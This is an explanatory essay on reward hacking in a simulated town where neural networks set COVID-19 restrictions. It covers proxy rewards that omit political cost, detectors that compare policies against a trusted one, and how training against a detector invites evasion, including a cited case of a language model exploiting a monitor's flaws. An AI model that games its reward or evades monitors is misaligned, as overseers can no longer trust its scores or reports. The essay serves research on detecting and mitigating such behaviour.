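# Reward hacking in the COVID-response environment of Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt

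## The pandemic simulator and its original reward (2020)

Reward hacking happens when a program trained to maximise a score raises it in a way that defeats the score's purpose. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied it in several simulations, including one in which a neural network sets a small town's COVID-19 restrictions. They trained networks of different sizes on a score that counted health and the economy but left out political cost. As network size increased, performance on that score improved, but performance on the score that included political cost fell suddenly.

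Kompella, Capobianco and colleagues had built the town for an earlier paper, *Reinforcement Learning for Optimization of COVID-19 Mitigation Policies* (2020), to find out whether a computer could learn when to tighten and loosen restrictions. Most of them worked at Sony AI, the research arm of the electronics company, or at the University of Texas at Austin. Peter Stone, a computer scientist with a post at both, writes in Sony AI's *The Challenge to Create a Pandemic Simulator* (2021) that the idea grew out of meetings of the university's COVID-19 modelling group in spring 2020.

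Many epidemic models sort a population into compartments such as "infected" and "recovered" and track only the flows between them. Stone's team built PandemicSimulator to simulate individual people in particular places, so that closing a school or capping the size of a party would change who meets whom. They released the code with a standard interface for learning programs.

### Learning to govern by trial and error

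Reinforcement learning trains a program by letting it act, scoring the results, and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. In PandemicSimulator, the program acts as the government. At the end of each simulated day, it receives an *observation*, which consists of a summary of test results and hospital cases and the current restrictions. It then takes an *action*, making the restrictions one step stricter, making them one step looser, or leaving them alone. The simulator runs the next day and returns a *reward*, a single number that scores how the day went.

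Here, *policy* always means the rule that maps each observation to the next action, not the set of measures a government adopts. A neural network implements the policy and outputs a probability for each of the three actions. A *rollout* is one simulated run of the epidemic under a given policy. Training consists of many rollouts, with small changes to the network along the way so that actions followed by a high total reward become more probable.

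A policy can learn to act early because it is trained to maximize total reward rather than the reward of a single day. Closing shops today lowers the reward immediately but may keep a hospital from filling up three weeks later. Kompella and colleagues discounted future rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, so with one action a day, a penalty 30 days ahead still counts about 74% as much as a penalty now.

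Designers must convey what they want to a policy through its reward, but often they cannot measure what they care about, or they leave part of it out. They then train on a *proxy reward*, which stands in for the *true reward*, the score that would count everything they care about. Pan and colleagues give the example of a video site that wants contented users but trains its recommendations on watch time, which is easy to measure. A policy hacks the reward when it raises the proxy reward in a way that lowers the true reward.

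### A town of 1,000 people

The standard town has about 1,000 inhabitants, with ages drawn from the American population. They live in 300 homes and share five offices, a school, a few shops and hair salons, and one hospital with room for 10 critically ill patients. The simulation advances one hour at a time. Children attend school and working adults go to their assigned workplace. Adults also shop for groceries once a week and visit the hairdresser once a month, and households occasionally hold parties. In any given hour, each person has a 1% chance of ignoring the rules.

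Every type of place has contact rates, which differ for workers and visitors. In a shop with 10 workers and 20 visitors, a worker-to-worker rate of 0.5 and a worker-to-visitor rate of 0.3 mean that a worker meets about five colleagues and six customers in an hour. The simulator draws these meetings at random, hour by hour. Each infected person *k* has an individual spread rate *a*ₖ, the chance of passing on the virus in one such contact, and the rates vary around a mean of 0.03 so that some people spread the disease more than others. A healthy person's risk for the day is one minus the chance of escaping every contact:

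P(infected today) = 1 − ∏ (1 − *a*ₖ), multiplied over all contacts with infected people in the 24 hours.

A person who has eight hourly contacts with one infected colleague of average spread rate therefore has a 1 − 0.97⁸, or about 22%, chance of infection. Face coverings multiply the spread rate by 0.6, which lowers the risk over the same working day to about 14%.

Each person moves through a version of the SEIR model, whose states are susceptible, exposed, infected and recovered. For about three days, exposed people carry the virus but cannot yet pass it on. Kompella and colleagues divide infected people into those who develop symptoms, about 57% of cases, and those who never do. Both groups are infectious. Some people with symptoms become critically ill and need one of the 10 hospital places. This is much more common among the old. Those who can't get a place because the hospital is full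 are more likely to die. With no restrictions, everyone in the town catches the virus, infections peak around day 25, and critical cases far exceed the hospital's 10 places.

The government cannot see most of this. Each day the simulator tests only 2% of people without symptoms and 30% of people with them, and a few results are wrong. It assumes a positive test for everyone critically ill or dead, so the hospital figures are the most reliable, but they come late. The government's figures therefore understate the epidemic and lag behind its true course.

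Its tools are five regulation stages, modelled on the tiers that real cities used. The last column of the table lists each stage's daily penalty under the reward described below.

| Stage | Rules for individuals | Cut in contact rates | Largest gathering (normal / high risk) | Closed | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | no limit | nothing | 0 |
| 1 | stay home if sick, better hygiene | none | 50 / 25 | nothing | 0.0125 |
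| 2 | the same, plus face coverings | 30% | 25 / 10 | schools, hair salons | 0.035 |
| 3 | as stage 2 | 50% | none allowed | schools, hair salons | 0.065 |
| 4 | as stage 2 | 70% | none allowed | schools, hair salons, offices, retail stores | 0.1 |

Since an action moves the town by one stage at most, going from no restrictions to the strictest takes four days of decisions.

### The reward formula

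Kompella and colleagues wanted the policy to keep critical cases within the hospital's capacity while leaving the economy as open as possible. With *n* critical patients, capacity *C* and the current stage, the reward for a day is

r = −0.4 · max((n − C)/C, 0) − 0.1 · (stage/4)^1.5

and they subtract a further 0.02 for each stage by which the restrictions changed, to discourage constant switching. All the terms are penalties, so the best possible day scores zero.

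Suppose 15 people are critically ill in the standard town, where hospital capacity *C* is 10, and the government is at stage 2. The hospital is over capacity by half, so the health penalty is 0.4 times 0.5, or 0.2. The economic penalty is 0.1 times (2/4)^1.5, or about 0.035. The day scores roughly −0.235. On another day, 8 people are critically ill and the government is at stage 4, with offices and shops shut. The hospital has room for all 8 patients, so the health penalty is zero, and the strictest stage brings the full economic penalty of 0.1. That day scores −0.1, which is better than the first.

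These numbers involve some value judgements. The reward has no penalty for the first ten critical patients and subtracts 0.04 a day for each one after that. A day at stage 4 is therefore penalized as much as leaving about two and a half patients without a place for a day. The reward has no term for deaths and reflects them only insofar as an overfull hospital causes them. The authors called their conversion of stages into costs arbitrary and wrote that anyone making real decisions would need to use the actual economic costs.

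The formula also has no political term. The penalty for Stage 4 is 0.1 whether the hospital is overflowing or empty, because the two penalties are added together and neither depends on the other. A government that closes offices before anyone looks ill therefore receives the same daily penalty for the closure as one that closes them at the height of the wave, though residents would probably object more to the early closure. Kompella and colleagues describe the choice of measures as "a highly polarizing issue" in their ethics statement, but they left politics out of the reward. They had no pressing need to include it, since their purpose was to demonstrate that learning works in the simulator.

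Work on reward hacking later studied this gap. Pan and colleagues used a true reward with a political cost and trained on a proxy without it. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) keeps this division. Its proxy has terms for infections, for the stage and for smooth changes of stage, weighted 10, 0.1 and 0.01, and its true reward adds a political term with a weight of 10. The later rewards resemble the 2020 formula, but their health term counts infections, while the original counted only patients in excess of hospital capacity.

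### The first learned policy

Kompella and colleagues wrote several policies by hand as baselines. Three of them jump from stage 0 to stage 4 once 10 people are infected and stay there for 30 days. One then reopens at once, another in steps of five days, and the third in steps of ten. The slowest reopening led to the fewest deaths of the three. It brought a second wave when the town returned to stage 0, but the wave stayed low enough for the hospital to cope. Two other policies imitated what Sweden and Italy did early in the pandemic. The Italian policy was much stricter and led to fewer deaths.

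Soft Actor-Critic produced the learned policy by training two networks together. The actor is the policy and receives only the noisy test summary and the current stage. The critic estimates future reward and receives the true infection numbers, which is fair because it is used only during training. Both networks were small, with 128 units per hidden layer. Each training rollout lasted 120 simulated days, and training took about a million steps, or about four hours.

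Over 30 test runs with fixed random seeds, the learned policy beat the slow hand-written reopening on every measure the authors plotted. Around day 40 it switched back and forth between stages 3 and 4. A real government would be reluctant to announce such frequent changes, so the authors also tried letting the policy act only every third day or once a week. Acting every third day worked well, and acting weekly lowered the reward slightly. The policy also worked in a town of 10,000 without retraining. In the plotted runs with weekly changes, it paused at stage 2 before reopening the schools, apparently to hold down the second wave, though the authors left open whether schools were the reason.

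In the longer journal version, *Agent-Based Markov Modeling for Improved COVID-19 Mitigation Policies*, Capobianco, Kompella and colleagues (2021) kept the reward formula, enlarged the networks and trained for about two million steps. The learned policy again beat the slow reopening on peak infections, hospital overflow, deaths and total reward. However, the hand-written policies were not very strong competition. They follow a timetable once the first trigger trips, and none uses a plain rule such as "go up a stage when the hospital is nearly full". The experiments show that a policy which responds to the epidemic can beat a good timetable, but it is harder to tell how much of that gain needed a neural network.

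### How far to trust the town

Many of the simulator's numbers are guesses, and the authors label them as such. The contact rates and testing rates in the 2020 paper carry the note "our best guess". Other values came from medical studies or, for the length of hospital stays, from records in Austin. (Pan and colleagues describe the population and infection settings of their own version as based on Austin data.)

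Kompella and colleagues fitted one number, the mean spread rate, to a real outbreak. They tried values from 0.01 to 0.03 and looked for the one at which simulated deaths peaked after about 30 days, as in Sweden, which they chose because it had the lightest restrictions in the first wave. The best match was 0.03, the top of the range. A year later, Capobianco and colleagues added bars and restaurants to the town and arrived at 0.0206 by matching Swedish hospital admissions instead, which peaked after about ten weeks. At that rate, the eight contacts with an infected colleague carry a risk of about 15%, compared with 22% at the earlier rate. Such a large change from using different data and adding a few locations suggests that the calibration determines the spread rate only loosely.

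Chen and Zilka (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Pandemic Intervention Policies with MORL*, count the 2020 paper among the many that never validated their simulators against the recorded course of an epidemic. This is slightly harsh given the Swedish fit, but matching the date of a peak is a much weaker test than matching the curve. They also object that models that track every person become too slow for a whole country. They measured this on a different, cruder simulator, but PandemicSimulator's timings are consistent with it. A step takes 25 milliseconds with 1,000 people and 500 milliseconds with 10,000, which is twenty times as long for ten times the population.

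These weaknesses matter less for studying reward hacking than for public health. Pan and colleagues compare two scores computed on the same simulated days, and a policy can do well on one and badly on the other even if the virus spreads a third too fast. Kompella and colleagues themselves cautioned against using the simulator to judge what real governments should have done. They wrote that its free parameters can change its behaviour dramatically, and that they had calibrated it mainly to show that calibration was possible. Before anyone used it for a real decision, local experts would have to fit it to their community's history and replace the five stages with the measures available to them. Even then its projections would be approximate. No real community had adopted any of the learned policies.

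## Leaving out political cost and what larger networks then did (2021 to 2022)

By 2021 researchers had seen many programs exploit flaws in their rewards, but nobody had studied systematically when this happens. Pan and colleagues asked whether this exploitation gets worse as policies become more capable. They presented early results in 2021 at a workshop of NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, and the full paper in 2022 at ICLR, another machine learning conference. The workshop version measured capability by the size of the network, how finely the policy could control its actions, and how much noise its observations contained. The ICLR version added the length of training. In the COVID environment, the main experiment varied network size, and a smaller one varied how much the government could observe.

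### One reward for training, another for scoring

Pan and colleagues gave the simulated government a proxy reward and trained networks whose sizes spanned orders of magnitude. They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which limits how far the action probabilities can move in one update, because a big change based on a few noisy rollouts can ruin a working policy. They then scored each trained network's behaviour on both the proxy reward and the true reward, which they had not used in training.

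Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt sorted flawed proxies into three kinds. A *misweighted* proxy has the right terms but gets their relative importance wrong. A proxy with an *ontological* error uses a different quantity to capture the same goal, such as average speed in place of commuting time. A proxy with a *scope* error measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a period. For example, a city that monitors only its motorways may push congestion onto local streets.

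In the COVID environment, one proxy gave health too little weight, which is misweighting. The other ignored political cost, which Pan and colleagues classed as an ontological error, though it could also be called misweighting because leaving out a term is the same as giving it a weight of zero. Both proxies included economic cost, so a policy trained on either still lost reward for every day of restrictions.

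Larger networks did worse on the true reward when the proxy left out political cost, with a sharp drop past a certain size, but not when it gave health too little weight. A likely reason is that the misweighted proxy still penalized everything the designers cared about, whereas a policy trained without the political term could run up political cost without penalty.

Besides the COVID environment, Pan and colleagues studied a motorway junction with some self-driving cars, an insulin pump for a diabetes patient, and an Atari game. They tried nine proxies across the four environments. With five of the proxies, the true reward fell as networks grew. In four of those five cases they identified a phase transition, their term for a capability threshold at which behaviour changes in kind and the true reward drops sharply. At the junction, for instance, a proxy that rewarded average speed led the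 self-driving cars to block the on-ramp so that traffic already on the motorway could flow freely.

### What the political term penalizes

The main text of the ICLR paper describes the COVID rewards in words. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, print formulas for the true reward and for the proxy without political cost, and credit both to Pan and colleagues. In their version the true reward for a day is

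r = −10·C − 10·P − 0.1·(s/4)^1.5 − 0.02·|change in s|

where *C* is the share of the population that is critically ill, *s* is the regulation stage and *P* is the political penalty. The proxy is the same formula without the *P* term. *P* is zero unless the government has just raised the stage. If it has, *P* depends on ρ, the share of the population that was infected, critically ill or dead on the previous day:

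P = ((0.005 − ρ)/0.005)² if ρ is below 0.005, and 0 otherwise.

The penalties for strict stages and for changing stage match the formula of Kompella and colleagues, but here every critical patient lowers the reward, not only those the hospital has no room for. This strengthens the incentive to act before the hospital comes under strain.

In a town of 1,000 people, the threshold of 0.5% is five people. The formula gives these political costs for raising restrictions by one stage:

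| People infected, critically ill or dead | Political cost of one step up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0.4 |
| 5 or more | 0 |

These penalties are much larger than the others. In the same town, the penalty is 0.1 for each day at stage 4 and 0.01 a day for each critically ill person. Going up one stage when nobody is ill is therefore penalized as much as 100 days at stage 4, and a run lasts only 192 days.

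The term applies only when the government tightens restrictions. A government that climbs to stage 4 early is penalized for four steps and can then stay there without further penalty, even if the virus disappears. The dead also count towards ρ permanently, so once five of the 1,000 inhabitants have died, the government can tighten at any time without penalty, however few people are ill.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* gives the same weights, except that the weight on changes of stage is 0.01 instead of 0.02, so at least one of these versions must differ from the one Pan and colleagues used. The discrepancy is minor, because a climb from stage 0 to stage 4 is penalized by 0.08 at one weight and 0.04 at the other. The paper also describes the health term as counting infections. If taken literally, this difference would matter more, because far more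 people catch the virus than become critically ill.

### Acting earlier

Pan and colleagues compared how a smaller and a larger network handled the epidemic. The larger network raised restrictions much sooner, while few patients were in intensive care. It averaged both lower intensive-care use and a lower regulation stage.

Acting early can reduce harm to both health and the economy because infections multiply. Suppose cases double every five days without restrictions and halve every week under strict ones. A government that waits ten days has four times as many cases, and it needs two extra weeks of strict rules to return to the earlier level. The larger policy did better than the smaller one on health and the economy. It did worse on the true reward because it imposed restrictions when residents could see little sign of an epidemic.

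Under the formula above, the health and economic gains would have to be very large to offset this. A policy that climbs in two steps from stage 0 to stage 2 while two people in the town are infected incurs 7.2 in political penalties. To make up for that, it would have to avoid 72 days at stage 4 or 720 patient-days of critical illness. A policy that waited for the fifth case would incur no political penalty.

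Later papers describe the behaviour less precisely. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) write that training on the proxy produces a policy that keeps restrictions high even when infection rates are low. This may be accurate for the policies they trained, which started from a policy that imitated real governments. As a description of the 2022 result, it makes the problem sound like too much lockdown, when the larger policy's average stage was lower. In their 2026 paper, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues go further and summarize the proxy as encouraging strict restrictions, but their formula for it contains only penalties, one of which grows with the strictness of the rules.

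Pan and colleagues also tested whether better information has the same effect as a larger network. They increased the rate of random testing to give the government a more accurate picture of the epidemic. The proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell slightly. One explanation is that a government with more tests finds an outbreak sooner and responds while tightening restrictions is still unpopular. But this is weak evidence of hacking, because the change was small and the proxy reward did not clearly rise. It should have risen if the policy was using the extra information to exploit the missing term.

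### Hacking with correlated rewards

A designer who worries about a proxy might check whether it correlates with the true reward on a sample of runs. Pan and colleagues did this with 30 rollouts from an early checkpoint, a copy of the network saved near the start of training, and 30 from a trained one. They computed the Pearson correlation between the two rewards, which runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when runs with a high proxy reward also tend to have a high true reward. They found that hacking could occur even when the correlation was positive.

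The two COVID rewards differ only in the political cost term, so they can be closely correlated even when a larger network does better on the proxy and worse on the true reward. Some epidemics are milder than others by luck, and a mild epidemic raises both scores. Suppose a small network gets proxy rewards of −10, −12 and −14 in three rollouts and has a political cost of 1 in each, so its true rewards are −11, −13 and −15. A larger network gets −6, −8 and −10 on the proxy, but it tightens restrictions early every time and has a political cost of 9, so its true rewards are −15, −17 and −19. The two rewards are perfectly correlated within each network's rollouts, yet the larger network averages 4 points higher on the proxy and 4 points lower on the true reward. Correlation measures whether the two scores vary together from run to run, so a political cost that is the same in every run does not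 affect it.

A sample of rollouts also covers only the situations that one policy encounters. If a policy rarely tightens restrictions before an outbreak is obvious, its rollouts contain little political cost, and the proxy looks like an excellent substitute for the true reward. Training can then lead to a policy that tightens early, which makes the proxy and the true reward diverge. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) later based its definition of reward hacking on this problem.

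Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) set a much stricter standard in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*. They call a proxy unhackable if no policy change under consideration can raise the proxy's expected total while lowering that of the true reward. A good correlation on a few rollouts therefore cannot establish that a proxy is unhackable. They also showed that leaving terms out of the true reward usually fails to produce an unhackable proxy. The COVID proxy is an example, since it is the true reward with one term removed, and a policy can raise it by tightening early while the true reward falls.

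### Reward hacking or good public health?

Fewer people ended up in intensive care under the larger policy, and the rules were looser on average. Its fault was its political cost, which the researchers had included in the true reward. The policy does worse overall only if its additional political cost, after weighting, exceeds its gain on the proxy, so with a low enough weight the same behaviour would count as an improvement. If the weight were 1 instead of 10, for example, raising restrictions by one stage with two people infected would reduce the true reward by 0.36, less than four days at stage 4 would.

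Public resentment has no effect in the simulator, so the simulator can't show what the weight should be. Its residents ignore the rules 1% of the time whether or not the rules seem justified, so early restrictions work as well as late ones. In a real town, people might stop complying with rules that seemed pointless, and some of the health gains would disappear. This is a reason to include some kind of political cost, but it doesn't justify a threshold of 0.5% or a weight of 10 in particular.

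Pan and colleagues can reply that their argument does not require the political term to be correct. They were studying what happens when designers care about something but train on a reward that omits it. The larger network would have served designers with the preferences in this true reward badly, but judging by the proxy score, they would have thought it served them well. I find no flaw in that reply as far as reward design goes.

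The COVID result does not show that acting early is bad policy, because the researchers built that judgment into the true reward. The traffic example is more persuasive, since almost everyone would agree without a formula that cars should not block an on-ramp.

### Is it a phase transition?

In physics, a phase transition is an abrupt change at a critical point, as when water freezes. Pan and colleagues borrowed the term and marked the threshold on a plot of reward against network size. A plot like this has a limited number of sizes, each several times larger than the last, so a decline spread over a wide range of sizes can look like a sudden drop between two neighbouring points. Two networks of the same size can also learn different strategies by chance. To tell a sudden drop from a steep but gradual one, researchers would need to test many sizes close to the threshold and repeat the training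 at each.

The true reward could fall sharply even if the policy changed gradually as networks grew, because the political cost of tightening rises faster the earlier the policy tightens. If each increase in network size led the policy to tighten one case earlier, at five cases, then four, three and two, the political cost of each step up would go from 0 to 0.4, 1.6 and 3.6. Comparing a smaller and a larger network shows that they behaved differently, but not how quickly behaviour changed as size increased.

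The size threshold may also depend on how the network is trained. In the 2025 experiments, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues consistently got reward hacking in this environment from a network with two hidden layers of 128 units, or roughly 57,000 parameters. They started training from the policy that imitated real governments and used a different training schedule.

Pan and colleagues concluded from the transitions that extrapolating trends from less capable systems is not enough to ensure that more capable ones are safe. This holds even if the drop in true reward was steep rather than discontinuous, because a developer who tested networks up to just below the threshold and projected the trend would have missed it either way. Most developers would be in a worse position, since they cannot compute the true reward and would see only the proxy score improving.

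Four transitions among nine proxies show that such surprises happen, but they are little evidence of how common they are elsewhere. Developers could also extrapolate a measure other than reward, such as the number of cases at which a policy first tightens restrictions. That number might change steadily with network size and give some warning before the true reward collapses. Pan and colleagues also proposed using behaviour as a warning sign, by comparing a new policy's actions with those of a policy that people already trust.

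## Detecting the bad policies without seeing the true reward (2022)

Pan and colleagues set up a detection task, Polynomaly, for designers who cannot compute the true reward. A detector receives an unknown policy and a *trusted policy*, which people have checked and found acceptable though not the best. It must label the unknown policy acceptable or problematic using only these two policies.

This approach is attractive because nobody has to identify what is missing from the proxy. People who approve a policy after watching it handle several epidemics may be considering political cost even if they could not write a formula for it. A new policy that acts much like the approved one will probably have a similar political cost.

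### The COVID test set

Pan and colleagues built test sets from the traffic and COVID environments by training networks of different sizes. The COVID set contains 13 policies trained on the proxy that omits political cost, each with 32 rollouts of 200 steps. One author labelled the policies by comparing their true rewards. The team dropped any that the labeller found ambiguous, which left seven acceptable policies and six problematic ones.

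Pan and colleagues chose a small network, with two layers of 16 units, as the trusted policy because their earlier experiments had shown that small networks earn a reasonable true reward without hacking. The detector never receives the true reward, but the researchers needed it to pick the trusted policy and label the others. A designer without a true reward would have to rely on people's judgement to choose the trusted policy, and would have no labels for checking the detector. Dropping the ambiguous policies also makes the task easier than in practice, where a designer would have to decide about those too.

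### How the detectors work

The baseline detectors measure how differently the two policies act. They run the unknown policy in the simulator and, at each step, compute the distance between its action distribution (its probabilities for raising, lowering and keeping the current stage) and the trusted policy's. The score is either the mean of these distances or their range (the largest minus the smallest). The detector classifies a policy as problematic if its score is above some threshold.

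Pan and colleagues tried two measures of distance. For action distributions *p* and *q*, the Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each of them with their average, *m* = (*p* + *q*)/2:

JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/mᵢ)

The Hellinger distance compares the square roots of the probabilities:

H(p, q) = ½ Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²

Many textbooks take the square root of this last expression and call the result the Hellinger distance. Both measures are zero when the two distributions are identical.

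Suppose that on one day the trusted policy gives probabilities of 0.1 to raising the stage, 0.1 to lowering it and 0.8 to keeping it, while the unknown policy gives 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Lowering contributes nothing to the Hellinger distance because both policies give it the same probability. Raising and keeping each contribute (√0.8 − √0.1)², or 0.334, and the distance is half their sum, which is also 0.334. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is similar, at 0.310.

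If the two policies agree exactly on the other 199 days, the mean Hellinger distance is only 0.334/200, or about 0.0017, while the range is 0.334. A second unknown policy might be slightly more inclined to tighten every day, with probabilities of 0.15, 0.1 and 0.75 compared with the trusted policy's 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. Its distance is about 0.003 every day, so it looks worse than the first unknown policy by the mean but much better by the range, which is zero.

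This may help explain why the range worked better in the COVID environment, although Pan and colleagues do not offer this explanation. Political cost arises only on days when the government tightens restrictions. A handful of early steps can account for most of it, and an average over 200 days would barely reflect them.

However, a policy that differed drastically from the trusted one by the same amount every day would still have a range of zero, so the range would not detect it. Because the range depends on just two steps of a run, a single odd but harmless decision can also make a good policy look bad.

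### Results on thirteen policies

Pan and colleagues scored the detectors by AUROC and F-1. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen problematic policy a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would give 50%. F-1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged policies that are problematic, and recall, the share of problematic policies that are flagged. It is high only if precision and recall are both high. They reported the best F-1 that any threshold could achieve.

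Pairing each of the six problematic policies with each of the seven acceptable ones gives 42 pairs to rank, so each published percentage corresponds to a whole number of pairs. Each F-1 score also corresponds to a specific number of false alarms. The table adds these counts to the published results.

| Detector | AUROC | Pairs ranked correctly | Best F-1 | Problematic policies caught | False alarms |
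|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean Jensen-Shannon | 45.2% | 19 of 42 | 0.706 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 7 |
| Mean Hellinger | 59.5% | 25 of 42 | 0.750 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 7 |
| Range Hellinger | 88.1% | 37 of 42 | 0.923 | 6 of 6 | 1 of 7 |

The mean Jensen-Shannon detector did slightly worse than chance. Its F-1 score of 0.706 is not much better than the 0.632 it would get by flagging all 13 policies. The range detector did much better, catching all six problematic policies with one false alarm.

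All five of the range detector's ranking errors involve the same acceptable policy. At the best threshold, the other six acceptable policies score below every problematic one, giving 36 correct pairs. The one remaining correct pair and all five errors must therefore come from the seventh. It differed from the trusted policy more than five of the six problematic policies did, but its true reward was good enough for the labeller to accept it.

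If the labeller had called that one policy ambiguous, the range detector would have scored 100% instead of 88%. A set of 13 policies is too small to measure a detector's quality precisely when one person's judgement of one policy can change the result that much. The result is probably not pure luck, because a detector that ranked the policies at random would get at least 37 pairs right only about 1% of the time, and the best of three such detectors would do so about 3% of the time. But that only makes it likely that the range carries some information about these 13 policies, which all came from the same environment and proxy.

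A simpler rule, flagging every network above a certain size without running it, might have worked as well on this set, because the true reward had dropped beyond that size. The rule would miss a small network that hacks, such as the one Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later trained.

The best F-1 score is also an optimistic estimate of how well a detector would work in practice, because finding the best threshold requires the labels. A designer with one new policy and no true reward would have to choose a threshold in advance.

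The traffic results raise the same difficulty about the choice of detector. Pan and colleagues ran the same three detectors on four traffic tasks, three at a motorway junction where cars merge and one at a bottleneck, with these AUROC scores:

| Traffic task | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, misweighted proxy | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, scope error | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
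| Merging, ontological error | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, misweighted proxy | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |

The range did worse than the mean on three of the other four tasks. A designer who had tested detectors on those three would have picked the mean for the COVID environment, where it performed close to chance. The range won on both tasks with an ontological error, COVID and merging, which could mean that this kind of flaw produces short, sharp departures from normal behaviour. But two tasks are weak evidence, and in the merging task the departure is long, because the cars keep blocking the on-ramp. Pan and colleagues concluded only that different detectors suit different tasks and that better ones were probably possible.

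### Different is not the same as harmful

The detectors measure how much a policy differs from the trusted policy, but a different policy may be better. The trusted policy is acceptable rather than optimal, so any policy that improves on it must act differently somewhere. For example, a policy that reopened sooner after a wave without causing more illness would earn a higher true reward but still look suspicious.

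*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) directly tests this problem in four gridworlds, small simulations in which a program moves around a board of squares. For each one, the researchers trained a safe policy, a policy that hacked the observed reward, and a policy trained on the true reward. They ranked the three by observed reward minus a weighted penalty for distance from the safe policy, and looked for a weight that would put the true-reward policy first. In many cases no weight did. Either a weight large enough to push the hacking policy down also pushed the true-reward policy below the safe one, or the true-reward policy never overtook the hacking one. They measured distance by the situations and actions a policy visits over a whole run, which captures more than Polynomaly's step-by-step comparison, so the problem is not only due to a crude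 measure.

A policy can also do harm while staying close to the trusted one at every step. *Correlated Proxies* gives an example from the diabetes environment, where a policy tends to give slightly less insulin than an ordinary one. Its action distribution stays similar, but the small differences accumulate until the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range. Restrictions can accumulate in the same way, since the stage a government chooses stays in force until the government changes it.

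These limits matter less if a detector is only used to choose which policies people should examine. The distances are available for each step, so a reviewer could go straight to the day when the two policies differed most, see that the government had tightened restrictions when two people were ill, and judge whether that was acceptable. A false alarm would then waste some of the reviewer's time. Detection alone does not prevent reward hacking, and someone still has to decide what to do with a flagged policy.

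A search turned up no later results on Polynomaly. Later work on detecting reward hacking has used other test sets, usually larger ones. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) used Atari games, simulated robots, gridworlds and some custom environments. Three experts labelled 2,156 runs, and on these the combined detectors had a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7%. One of the six detectors flags unusual sequences of actions, which is close to the idea behind Polynomaly. Another compares the proxy reward with the true reward, so it could not be used in the setting Pan and colleagues had in mind, where the designer cannot see the true reward. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested whether language models can spot cheating in 517 records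 of attempted solutions to programming tasks. Neither set of results shows how well a detector would do on the COVID policies.

### Training against a detector

Pan and colleagues suggested adding the detector to the training objective. The policy would then lose reward for behaviour the detector flags, and training would remove that behaviour. They noted that other researchers had recently shaped policies in a similar way to make them act more ethically.

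They also saw that once a detector's score is part of the reward, training will favour any behaviour that lowers the score, whether or not the behaviour is better. The detector then becomes another proxy that a policy can hack.

The earlier example shows how easily this could happen. A policy with an 80% chance of tightening on one day has a Hellinger distance of 0.334 from the trusted policy on that day. Suppose it instead had a 0.3 probability of tightening on each of five consecutive days, with 0.1 for loosening and 0.6 for no change, while the trusted policy stayed at 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The chance of tightening at least once in the five days would be 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, so the town would still be about as likely to get its restrictions early. But the distance on each day would be only 0.034. The range of the daily distances would fall by nine tenths and their mean by half.

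Pan and colleagues concluded that a detector used in training must be adversarially robust, meaning it must keep working when something is optimizing against it. They did not test any of their baselines this way, because they trained the 13 policies before applying any detector. The reported 88.1% was therefore measured on policies that had no incentive to evade detection.

The same problem has since appeared in work on language models. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that measures used to diagnose hacking become unreliable when developers also use them to steer training or decide when to stop it. In *Steering RL Training*, penalties from a monitor reduced reward hacking during a language model's training, but in some runs the model exploited flaws in the monitor.

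## Training methods tested on the same environment (2024 to 2026)

Pan and colleagues proposed training policies against a detector but did not test the idea. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, of the University of California, Berkeley, tested such a method on the COVID environment in *Correlated Proxies* (first posted in 2024 and presented at ICLR in 2025). Their method penalizes a policy during training for moving away from an ordinary *base policy*. A second neural network measures how far the policy has moved. This network keeps learning as the policy changes, which should make it harder to evade than a fixed detector.

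### A definition based on correlation

The method builds on a two-part definition of reward hacking. First, a reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward under the base policy. This correlation is calculated over single days, with each combination of situation and action weighted by how often it occurs under that policy, whereas the 2022 test by Pan and colleagues correlated totals for whole runs. Second, hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

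The first part rules out rewards that never resembled the goal. For example, maximizing the true reward multiplied by −1 would lower the true reward, but that score was never a plausible proxy. The second part sets the threshold at the base policy's performance, because if a trained policy does worse than that, the designer should have kept the base policy. A policy can therefore have a large political cost without counting as hacking, if its gains on health and the economy outweigh that cost.

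For the COVID environment, Laidlaw and colleagues trained the base policy to imitate the hand-written and national strategies that Kompella and colleagues had used as baselines. Every policy they then trained on the proxy started as a copy of this base policy.

### Penalizing where a policy ends up

Chatbot developers often use a similar penalty, which compares the trained model's action distribution with the original model's. A chatbot's whole response is usually treated as one action, with nothing after it. The government in the COVID environment acts repeatedly, so small differences in its actions can add up to a very different run, as in the diabetes example.

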